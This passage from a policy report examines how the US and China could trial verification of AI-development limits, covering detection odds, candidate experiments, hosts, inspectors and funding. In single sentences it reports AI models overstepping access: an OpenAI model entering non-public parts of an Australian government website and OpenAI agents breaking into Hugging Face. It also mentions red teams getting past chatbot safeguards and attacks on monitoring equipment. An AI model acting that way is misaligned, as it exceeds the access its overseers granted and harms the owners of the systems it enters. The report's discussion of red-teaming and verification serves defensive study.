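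The chance of detecting the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Here m is the average number of findings per month that the monitoring would produce, and w is the number of months before the cheat catches up. If m stays at 0.0319, the results are:

| Start of the cheating | Time to catch up | Chance of detection in time |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | 32% |
| Month 12 | 8.6 months | 24% |
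| Month 24 | 5.7 months | 17% |

Monitoring works equally well in the first and last rows, but cheating takes less time in the last. Under Gan's assumed costs and benefits, a 32% chance of detection is just enough to deter cheating. Keeping the chance at 32% would require about twice as many findings per month by month 24. A trial showing that inspectors detect cheating within ten months would therefore be reassuring at the start of the pause but useless a year later.

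These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the six-month gap and the initial 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chose the values that each country places on winning. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, even though in its main example the leading country would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting. The catch-up time shrinks in the model because chips keep accumulating, so it would stop shrinking if the treaty also stopped both countries from adding computing capacity. It would also be longer than 12 months from the start, because the 12-month figure assumes that the cheating country's computing capacity keeps growing while it catches up.

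Daley points out that better training methods could let a developer stay below a treaty's computing limit and still produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent. They could also make hidden projects smaller. Suppose a trial shows that analysts can reliably find a secret site with 10,000 chips. If better methods then halve the computing needed every year, and chips double in speed over two years, the same project would need only 1,250 chips at the end of those two years. The analysts could miss a site that small even if they were as skilled as before.

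Some models also perform better when they use more computing power to answer a question, so a developer could give a model new abilities without a new training run. A trial that measured only how well inspectors detect training would not cover this.

Daley proposes running short test cycles and revising them. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods for the nuclear test ban, a pace that would be far too slow for AI. Organizers could attach an expiry date to each result and list the chips, software and size of violation it covers. A new generation of chips would then require a new trial. This would work better for declared equipment than for secret projects, because a cheat would not disclose that it had found a more efficient training method.

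A finding that a check protects the host's secrets can also become outdated. A rival could store power readings that look harmless today and analyze them later with better AI. Repeating the trial could show that such readings now reveal secrets, but the host could not take back the ones it had already shared.

### What a pass is worth

A pass in a cooperative trial can make governments less careful, even when it is weak evidence that the verification system is sound. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that a system is sound. A sound system would pass a cooperative trial 95% of the time, but an unsound one would pass 80% of the time because nobody tries very hard to beat it. After a pass, the government should raise its estimate only to about 73%. If a sound system would still pass a harsher trial 95% of the time, but an unsound one would pass just 20% of the time, a pass should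 raise the estimate to about 92%.

A failure in the friendly trial would be more informative than a pass, since it should lower the estimate from 70% to about 37%. Friendly trials can therefore identify bad methods with little effort, but they are a poor basis for approving a method.

Before 1991, confidence in Iraq's promises discouraged people from looking further. Baute recalls that governments assumed countries without nuclear weapons would keep their treaty commitments, so inspectors needed to check only what those countries declared. In the late 1980s, public sources contained clear signs of Iraq's interest in centrifuges, and some intelligence agencies also knew something, but nobody pushed the IAEA to investigate. Governments could make a similar mistake after a successful AI trial by moving satellites and analysts to other work.

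Governments could also make the opposite mistake, dismissing every trial as artificial and throwing away good evidence, as the United States and its allies did in Iraq. Inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and did not return for almost four years. In that time, many officials came to believe the most alarming interpretations of weak intelligence. In March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and later searches did not contradict the IAEA. Baute thinks the agency should have done more to publicize its earlier results.

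### What the host learns

A trial lets the host watch inspectors at work. Once Iraqi officials understood how much access inspectors had after the war, they quickly began gathering incriminating documents and moving them from place to place to keep them out of inspectors' reach. Inspectors found an important set, which proved that Iraq had been designing a weapon, only because an informant tipped them off before the documents moved again.

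Inspectors learn from the contact as well. Several people who took part in the biological visits later worked on the inspections in Iraq, and Kelly considered their experience invaluable. Which side gains more depends partly on the inspection method. A host that knows inspectors will check 300 randomly chosen chips still can't tell which 300. But if it learns that they ignore power discrepancies below 2%, it can keep its cheating just under that level. Organizers could reveal the rules for random checks but use invented thresholds in the trial and keep the real ones secret. The trial would then be a less exact rehearsal, and the host might later work out the real thresholds from which discrepancies led to complaints.

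Publishing successful attacks can also help opponents of an agreement argue that it can't be verified. Daley gives the example of setting off a nuclear test in a large underground cavity, which muffles the seismic signal. The technique was real but difficult, and opponents of a complete test ban used the most favorable assumptions about it to argue that nobody could verify a ban. He suggests that a panel with security clearances, or one that both sides trust, should protect the details of sensitive attacks and publish only its conclusions and their uncertainty.

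If the panel included experts from both countries, they would all learn which attacks had worked. Engineers could fix many of the weaknesses before a treaty relied on the equipment. Others, such as the difficulty of telling a small data center from an ordinary building, may have no fix, and a government that had not known about them would learn of them from the trial.

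## Prospects for a joint US–China experiment

The 1988 experiment followed nearly a year of official talks about how to verify a limit on nuclear tests. The United States and China have not agreed on any limit on AI development, and their current talks about AI began only in September 2026.

### The official record

The two governments had tried talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks modest.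 According to Asia Society, the Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

Economic officials are in charge of the talks this time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first dialogue on AI, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. They held it during trade negotiations in New York, under what Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls the economic and trade consultation mechanism.

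Days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026". The White House also said that both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement calls it AI.

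The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Bessent has said the most about the agenda. In September he wanted to discuss protocols for runaway AI agents and for attacks by non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also said they had agreed to warn each other directly of serious incidents. China's public summary did not list these topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

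It is unclear whether the November round took place. A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had still not announced a date. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks but doesn't mention a session of the dialogue. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the next dialogue was set for that month. Officials may have held the talks as part of the summit, since Bessent had said in September that they would meet in Shenzhen. The only AI result Bessent announced afterward was the understanding that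 humans should take part in major military decisions.

Verification is not on the published agenda. The statements about the dialogue do not mention inspections, monitoring equipment or any limit on AI development that would need checking.

The incident channel could still lead to a joint experiment. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Washington could use the channel to say that it was an accident, but Beijing would want evidence, such as a log of the model's actions, and a way to check that nobody had edited the log. The two governments would then need some of the same methods as treaty inspectors.

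### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look at how cooperation on safety research could backfire. They describe four risks:

- The research could make AI systems more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country sharing its work.
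- It could expose sensitive information. Tests of whether a model can help build biological weapons, for example, draw on knowledge that governments keep secret.
- It could give a hostile partner an opening, such as the chance to put a back door in equipment that the two sides build together.

They conclude that verification research and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. This is plausible, because a device that records network traffic doesn't make anyone's model more capable. But verification research has its own dangers. Someone who learns to defeat a tamper-evident seal or forge a chip's signature could use that skill against an ordinary data center.

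The paper compares risks, not benefits, so it can't show which experiment would be most worth doing. Two of its contributors, Ben Harack and Robert Trager, also led the Oxford report that proposed a jointly verified data center, so the two works' support for verification research is not fully independent.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, the country being observed could inspect the visitors' aircraft and sensors before a flight or provide its own aircraft instead. An AI experiment could use similar rules for the inspectors' instruments.

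### Five candidate experiments

| Experiment | What each side would reveal | What it could gain | What would remain untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel tests of an open model | Its testing methods | An estimate of how much honest results differ | Chips and data centers |
| Joint scenario exercise | How its officials interpret rules and evidence | A shared definition of an incident | Equipment, and leaders' choices in a real crisis |
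| Shared attack on verification equipment | Some of its attack techniques | Equipment that both sides have tried to break | Installation across a large site |
| Reciprocal visits to a small cluster | Site layout, chip types and repair routines | Practice at hosting and inspecting a rival | Undeclared sites |
| Mutually verified data center | How it checks hardware, and eventually some secret data | A place to check work that neither side can show the other | Work that the host never submits |

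Parallel tests would be the easiest to arrange, because they fit the exchange on testing methods that Bessent described. Each government could use harmless questions to test one American and one Chinese model whose weights are public. The 2024 pilot among allies showed that even friendly teams can get quite different scores from the same model.

A small addition would make this a test of verification. A referee could put the model behind a chat window and hold 20 sessions, tossing a coin before each to decide whether to switch to a slightly altered version. Each team would then say which sessions used the altered model. A team that guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence that the team could detect the change. If neither team could, both governments would know not to rely on conversations alone to show that a company was using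 the model it had submitted.

Scenario exercises would suit the incident channel. Players could suppose that the Australian case had involved a Chinese server, then decide whether Washington had to report it, how quickly, and with what evidence. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, so military officers could join the exercise. The main risk would be showing a rival how officials think under pressure. Each side could limit that risk by sending former officials, though they would be less able to commit their governments to a definition afterward.

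A shared attack on verification equipment would produce better technical evidence. American and Chinese engineers would try to defeat the same network taps, seals and recomputation servers at a neutral site, with a public model running on the chips. Working separately at first would let them estimate how many weaknesses both teams had missed. Suppose the Americans find 12, the Chinese find 10, and six are on both lists. The Chinese team has found half of the Americans' 12, so it has probably found about half of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of 20:

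total ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

The teams have found 16 different weaknesses between them, which leaves about four undiscovered. If only two weaknesses had appeared on both teams' lists, the estimated total would be 60, and the equipment would need much more work.

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. Both teams will find the easy ones, so the real total will probably be higher. Secrecy would also distort the estimate. If the Chinese team had found 14 weaknesses but hid four that the Americans had missed, reporting all 14 would have raised the estimate from 20 to 28. A team that saved its best attacks would therefore make the equipment look safer than it was. Even so, a government would learn something from its own team's attacks, including those it kept secret.

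Reciprocal visits would most closely resemble the 1988 experiment. Each country could open a cluster of about 1,000 chips at a university or government laboratory. At 15 minutes per chip, five teams could check every chip in 50 hours, so the two sides would not need to agree on how to choose a sample. The visits would show whether the two governments could agree on escorts, instruments and a final report. They would reveal less about the technical methods than a domestic rehearsal could, because a host would probably be more reluctant to plant replicas for a rival's inspectors to find or miss publicly.

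The most ambitious idea, from Harack and colleagues, is a data center that both sides have verified. Engineers from both countries could watch the construction, choose components at random from larger batches, and take the spares apart to look for sabotage. Once both sides trusted the building, a host could send encrypted records there for recomputation, and the inspectors would receive only the verdict.

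The computers need not be expensive. To check one job in every thousand from a cluster of 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 100 chips, if re-running a job takes as much work as the original. Two separate sets, one trusted by each side, would take 200 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip and $38 billion per gigawatt, those would cost about $11 million. Guards and hardware checks would add to that, and re-running even a short stretch of a very large training run might need many more chips at once. A prototype could start with public models, but the facility is meant to handle companies' real weights, and persuading a company to send those would be much harder.

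### The argument over cooperation

Several Chinese scholars prefer narrow projects. They have suggested technical exchanges on safety testing and joint or parallel scenario exercises, and one called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, has similarly suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could be an obstacle. According to a text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, governments could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation when mistrust is deep.

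The United States and China can run experiments in parallel, each doing the same test on its own equipment and sharing only the results, so neither country's engineers enter the other's laboratory. But parallel experiments can't show how a rival would behave as a host or an inspector.

The Trump administration is wary of anything larger. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports dialogue but says it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent calls the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

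There is a serious argument for this position. The leading country would give up the most under an agreement to limit AI. American violations might also be easier to discover than Chinese ones, because analysts have fewer documents about Chinese sites. If one hidden project could be decisive, an agreement that only the United States obeyed would be worse for it than no agreement.

This is an argument against a treaty, whereas an experiment with public models would limit nobody. Opponents could answer that the experiment would create momentum for a treaty. They would be right to expect some, and Baker, who considers that momentum desirable, wants early systems partly for that reason.

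Opponents of a treaty might still want a demanding experiment, because planted violations and well-funded attacks could prove that a determined cheat would evade detection, if they are right about that. They have more reason to fear an easy demonstration, which officials could present as proof that verification works. Supporters should worry about that too, and about a government that keeps running experiments to postpone any limits, as some critics believed the Reagan administration did.

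Organizers could make the experiment easier to accept by describing it as work on incidents or measurement instead of arms control. This description would be accurate for parallel tests and scenario exercises, but reciprocal inspections of data centers would look like arms control whatever the organizers called them.

### Chips, spies and private owners

Export controls would affect the choice of equipment. According to AsiaOne, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy with a license. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including on chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers can rent computing power. American rules might therefore restrict a shared testbed with newer chips, even in a neutral country. The organizers could use H200s, which Amodo already has in its recomputation pilot. The encryption software in monitoring equipment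 could also need approval. Bucknall and colleagues list it among the items that American export rules can cover.

Testing only H200s would leave out the chips China makes itself. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s as the country tries to build its own alternatives, which he thinks are probably many years behind. A visit to a cluster of Huawei chips would let American engineers find out whether they are that far behind, so China might offer an Nvidia cluster instead. But a verification system that worked only on American chips would be of little use in China.

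The United States also has far more computing power than China. Using equal clusters of 1,000 chips would make the experiment look fair but leave open what a fair treaty would require. Inspecting the same number of sites in each country would cover a much larger share of China's computing power, while inspecting the same share would require American companies to host many more visits.

Fear of spying has grown this year. In April, the White House accused China of stealing American AI laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) reports that the accusation seemed to rest on American companies' suspicions that Chinese users had collected their models' answers through thousands of fake accounts. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports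 that Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November in a scandal over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry calls the spying accusations groundless, and Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets were compromised. Even so, an American official who invited Chinese engineers into a data center this winter would have to defend the decision in public.

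Private ownership is another obstacle. In 1988, the American and Soviet governments owned the bombs and the test sites, so they could invite each other. The largest American AI data centers belong to companies, some of which rent space to others. These companies might resist visits, as Pfizer did in the 1990s. A first experiment could avoid this problem by using a government or university cluster, but it would not show how to inspect a commercial campus where one tenant has agreed to a visit and its neighbor has not.

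### How far the 1988 precedent applies

Some of the 1988 arrangements would transfer easily. Each side could measure the same event with its own instruments, exchange site data in advance, and switch roles. A power meter beside a cluster is much less intrusive than a cable beside a nuclear bomb. Engineers could repeat a computing job hundreds of times in a week, which would let them measure a method's accuracy far better than two explosions allowed.

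The political situation is less similar. American and Soviet leaders already had a treaty with a limit of 150 kilotons, so everyone could see why a reading of 163 kilotons mattered. If American and Chinese engineers found that a power meter could detect 2,000 secret chips, neither government could say whether that was good enough, because they have not discussed how many chips would be too many. The two countries could still run the experiment and publish the smallest violation it detected, and negotiators could decide later whether that was sufficient.

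The 1988 teams also worked for officials who specialized in nuclear testing. The AI dialogue is part of a trade process, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, so a tariff dispute could interrupt work on power meters. A separate technical group, with engineers from both countries and its own budget, would be less exposed to trade disputes. Using engineers on both sides would also avoid a repeat of the mismatch between the delegations in Geneva.

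The private seismic project of 1986 may be a better precedent for the first step, because American scientists arranged it directly with their Soviet counterparts. American and Chinese researchers have similar connections. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common country of origin for foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author. Brookings and Tsinghua University have also led an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security for seven years. Edelman, a participant, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the dialogue is based on mutual interest rather than trust.

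An unofficial team could try the 20-session model test first, since it needs only public weights and a referee. The team could then ask to put a power meter in a Chinese university's cluster and offer the Chinese team the same access in the United States. Both governments would probably have to approve the visas and equipment. If either refused, the researchers would learn that even this much access was unacceptable, and the two presidents would avoid a public failure.

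## Who could host, staff and pay for trials

A test that uses only public model weights needs little more than a referee and some rented servers. Putting a power meter or a network tap into a working cluster is harder, because somebody has to lend the cluster, let outsiders in and accept what they publish.

### What a host has to supply

A host needs five things:

- A working cluster. Equipment that performs well on an idle server may fail once real users are sending jobs and technicians are replacing parts.
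- Legal authority to admit inspectors. A company that rents space in a data center can't open its neighbor's halls. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor can also count as exporting it, so a host might need a license before Chinese engineers arrived.
- Security clearance. The host's staff will learn which attacks work, and in later trials they may handle real model weights.
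- Independence from the company that built the equipment, so that the builder can't steer the attackers away from weak points.
- Freedom to publish failures.

The institute hosting Lucid's testbed seems to meet most of these conditions, but it has agreed to admit a company's equipment, not a rival government's inspectors. Other candidates compare roughly as follows:

| Host | Working cluster | Can admit inspectors | Clearance | Independent of the builder | Free to publish failures |
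|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institute | Enough to run models | Only to its own premises | Yes | Usually | If ministers allow it |
| National laboratory | Yes | With government approval | Yes | Not if it builds the equipment | Limited by secrecy rules |
| University or public research cluster | Yes, but small | Usually | Rarely | Usually | Usually |
| AI company | Yes, at full scale | At sites it controls | Some staff | Not when testing its own system | Unlikely without a contract |
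| Neutral state | Varies | Yes | Yes, but rivals may not accept it | Usually | Depends on the agreement |
| International body | No | Only where members agree | Varies | Yes | May need members' consent |

Britain's AI Security Institute is a strong candidate among the government institutes. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a staff of about 100, some of them from British intelligence agencies. Its red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Attacking a sealed network tap takes different skills, so the institute would need hardware specialists. Its American counterpart, CAISI, relies on agreements with AI companies, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) explains. A company's agreement to let CAISI test a model does not permit anyone to open its server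 racks.

Government hosts may also be unable to publish unfavorable results. In a two-day NIST exercise in October 2024, about 40 researchers attacked AI systems and found 139 new ways to break them. NIST never released the study, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). An outside referee could reduce this risk by holding a copy of the results, with the right to publish them on an agreed date.

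National laboratories have guards, cleared staff and experience with arms control. Sandia National Laboratories recommends that its own Cooperative Monitoring Center play a key role in dialogues between the two countries. The suggestion is reasonable, but Sandia has an interest in making it. Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, already has a testbed where energy companies can upload AI models and attack them, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. These laboratories would suit a secret domestic red team, but hosting Chinese engineers there would be awkward because the laboratories also work on nuclear weapons.

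A public research cluster would be easier to open to inspectors. *Scaling Compute*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes one possibility, a British laboratory that builds full racks of AI equipment so that startups can show that their hardware works. The laboratory has £50 million from ARIA and £20 million from a government department. It wasn't designed for verification, and startups might not want inspectors near their prototypes, but it has fewer secrets to protect than a company training a frontier model.

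No single candidate has everything a trial needs, so organizers would have to combine several. Britain and Norway did this for their warhead exercises, and the Ministry of Defence sponsored the British research, according to the UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*. For an AI trial, a university could lend the cluster, a government institute could plan the attacks, and a referee from a third country could keep the list of planted violations.

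### National teams or international inspectors

Past treaties give some guidance on who should do the inspecting. In bilateral treaties, the two parties nearly always inspect each other. In the multilateral treaties that Uppsala University examined, the parties inspected each other in 53% of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty did the inspecting in 26%, and an existing outside body did it in 21%.

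Much of the difference comes from the number of states involved. Two states can inspect each other, but 30 states form 435 pairs and could not easily organize inspections between every pair. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add that a state would find it harder to dismiss a neutral inspectorate's findings as political.

International bodies also have a larger role when one state suspects another. They conduct nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the Uppsala data, but only 21% of all mechanisms. Challenge inspections are concentrated in multilateral treaties, which use international inspectors more often anyway, so this difference may not show that states want a credible outsider for the hardest cases. The data also cover only what treaties provide for and don't measure how well inspectors performed.

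The two Uppsala analyses use the same data but differ in emphasis. One recommends starting with bilateral arrangements and preparing an international inspectorate for later. In the other, Andersson Sundén and colleagues call for a new organization built for AI, with continuous monitoring that would trigger inspections automatically. They oppose giving the job to the IAEA, which already carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

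For a first US–Chinese trial, each country should probably send its own inspectors, because creating an international team would take time. A neutral referee could still plant the violations and record each side's findings. Organizers could later have a national team and an international team look for the same violations, to learn whether the more neutral team is less skilled, which can't be determined from treaty texts.

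### Finding the people

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. A serious trial might need ten people to build the equipment, ten to attack it and several more to judge the results. If they all came from this group, many would be attacking their colleagues' designs or their own.

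Organizers could recruit attackers from neighboring fields. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May, held alongside a major computer security conference, where over 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them. A referee can explain the rules in an afternoon to people who break secure chips for a living, even if they know nothing about treaties.

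Pay is a bigger problem for a permanent inspectorate than for a trial. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on frontier AI. Hiring 20 engineers for three months would cost $650,000 at the top of the inspectors' range, but $5 million if each earned $1 million a year. AI companies could lend engineers instead. They would know the systems well, but they would be judging methods that might later constrain their employers.

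### The July statement and what followed

The best-known request for government help is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They do not ask any company to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi).

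In its response, IFP found that no organization had a mandate to make verification technology ready for use soon, and it proposed a consortium led jointly by CAISI and the industry. The consortium would fund research teams, arrange shared hardware for testing, run prize competitions and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data center. IFP also wants the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, and the National Science Foundation to start verification programs. DARPA's predecessor did similar work in Project Vela, which developed ways to monitor Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

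These are recommendations, and it is unclear whether the federal government has funded any of them since the statement. A consortium of American agencies and companies could improve the equipment considerably. But Chinese officials would still have little reason to trust the consortium's test results, so they would need to repeat the important tests themselves.

Part of IFP's plan is a contest between teams that could include national AI institutes and companies. Each team would get a cluster of less than one megawatt, enough for about 700 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, and run real AI jobs on it. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips. They could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one.

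Paying attackers for successful cheating would give them a much stronger reason to try hard than the hosts had in the British–Norwegian exercises. But two teams could arrange for one to cheat clumsily and the other to catch it, then split the prize for catching it. Fining the caught team at least as much as the other team won would remove the profit. The organizers should also penalize false accusations, since teams could otherwise win by accusing everyone.

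### Who pays now

IFP says one state-of-the-art AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster tens of millions. A facility secure enough to hold a company's most valuable models would cost more. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a small facility and $277 million to $345 million for a large one.

Few published funding programs match those prices. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, offered $2 million to $10 million for work on chips and their software, including prototypes, secure enclosures and red-teaming. One of its stated purposes was checking international agreements. The full $10 million would buy about three racks and leave almost nothing for engineers.

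ARIA has more money, but its Scaling Trust program is not paying for trial inspections. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes a program of nearly £50 million to help AI agents negotiate and coordinate securely on people's behalf. The program's public testing ground, the Arena, should open in early 2027. Grants range from £100,000 to £3 million, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026). The program also funds research on secure hardware and verifiable reports, so some of the results could be useful for treaties.

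Companies and philanthropists have also pooled money in the AI Safety Fund, which started in late 2023 and has over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the donors. The fund supports safety research and independent model evaluations in general, so proposals for verification equipment have to compete with other projects for grants.

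### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain may have the best chance of bringing governments together on this in 2027, when it leads the G20 group of large economies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that the prime minister presented the country as an honest broker. On 30 November, Burnham set out four principles for a "Manchester Compact":

- People can control AI and step in when it goes wrong.
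- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The announcement, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), does not mention trial inspections or any right for one state to check another. In Parliament that day, Burnham called the third principle "independent verification" and suggested that experts might work inside AI laboratories, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). This would be supervision of companies, but experts who worked inside a laboratory for months would learn a lot about what inspectors could examine without disrupting it.

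Britain could add trials to the plan using mostly existing institutions and funding. Its AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The latest budget provides £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defense, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. The government has not said how much of this will go to testing, but 1% of the new funding, or £5 million, would pay for a server rack and some engineers.

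Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the plan needs the United States and China on board. The United States pressed G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). In September all the members, including China, backed an approach that favors existing regulators (TechRepublic, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, 2026). The G20 is therefore unlikely to create a new inspectorate soon. A trial at an existing institute would not conflict with the G20's position, though China may not regard a host that is a close American ally as neutral.

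### When the company under test pays

Equipment makers have to test their own products, and someone has to pay them to do it, but this becomes a problem when a government relies on the results. A company that sells network taps gains from a good result. An AI company might prefer a bad result if it wants to avoid inspections, or a good one if it wants regulators to accept a cheap check instead of a demanding one. Readers who know who paid for a test therefore can't always tell which way to correct for bias.

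The field is so small that roles overlap. Amodo builds verification equipment, grades the field's progress and asks governments which claims they most want to verify. It is also helping ARIA build the Arena, which is for AI agents. This creates no direct conflict yet, but one would arise if ARIA used the Arena to compare Amodo's equipment with a competitor's.

A company can fund trials and let an intermediary choose the projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes a grant that goes through a British government research body, with outside experts reviewing the proposals. That grant funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, but the same arrangement could pay for test attacks on verification equipment. The intermediary has to last, however, and the Meridian Institute, which originally managed the AI Safety Fund for its donors, announced in June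 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, which now announces the fund's grants, is an industry body that four of the donor companies founded.

Philanthropic money isn't always independent of the industry either. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face. Redwood has a $36 million grant, but the next wave of safety funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings. A damaging finding could therefore reduce the wealth that pays for later investigations, though this doesn't show that any donor influenced Redwood's.

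Donated hardware creates a similar problem, because a company could take it back after an embarrassing result. Organizers could ask for ownership of the servers, or a loan that the company can't end early. They could also collect all the money before testing begins and pay the attackers a basic fee plus a bonus for each confirmed weakness, so that nobody would lose income by finding a fault.

The hardest term to negotiate may be the right to remove secrets from the final report. Liam Byrne, a British member of Parliament, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. Some of those redactions may have protected legitimate secrets, but readers can't tell because they can't see what was removed. In a trial, a referee with access to the full report could decide each disputed redaction, and the published version could state how many weaknesses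 it left out and how serious they were. The company and the attackers should agree on these rules before the first attack, when neither side knows which of them the rules will favor.
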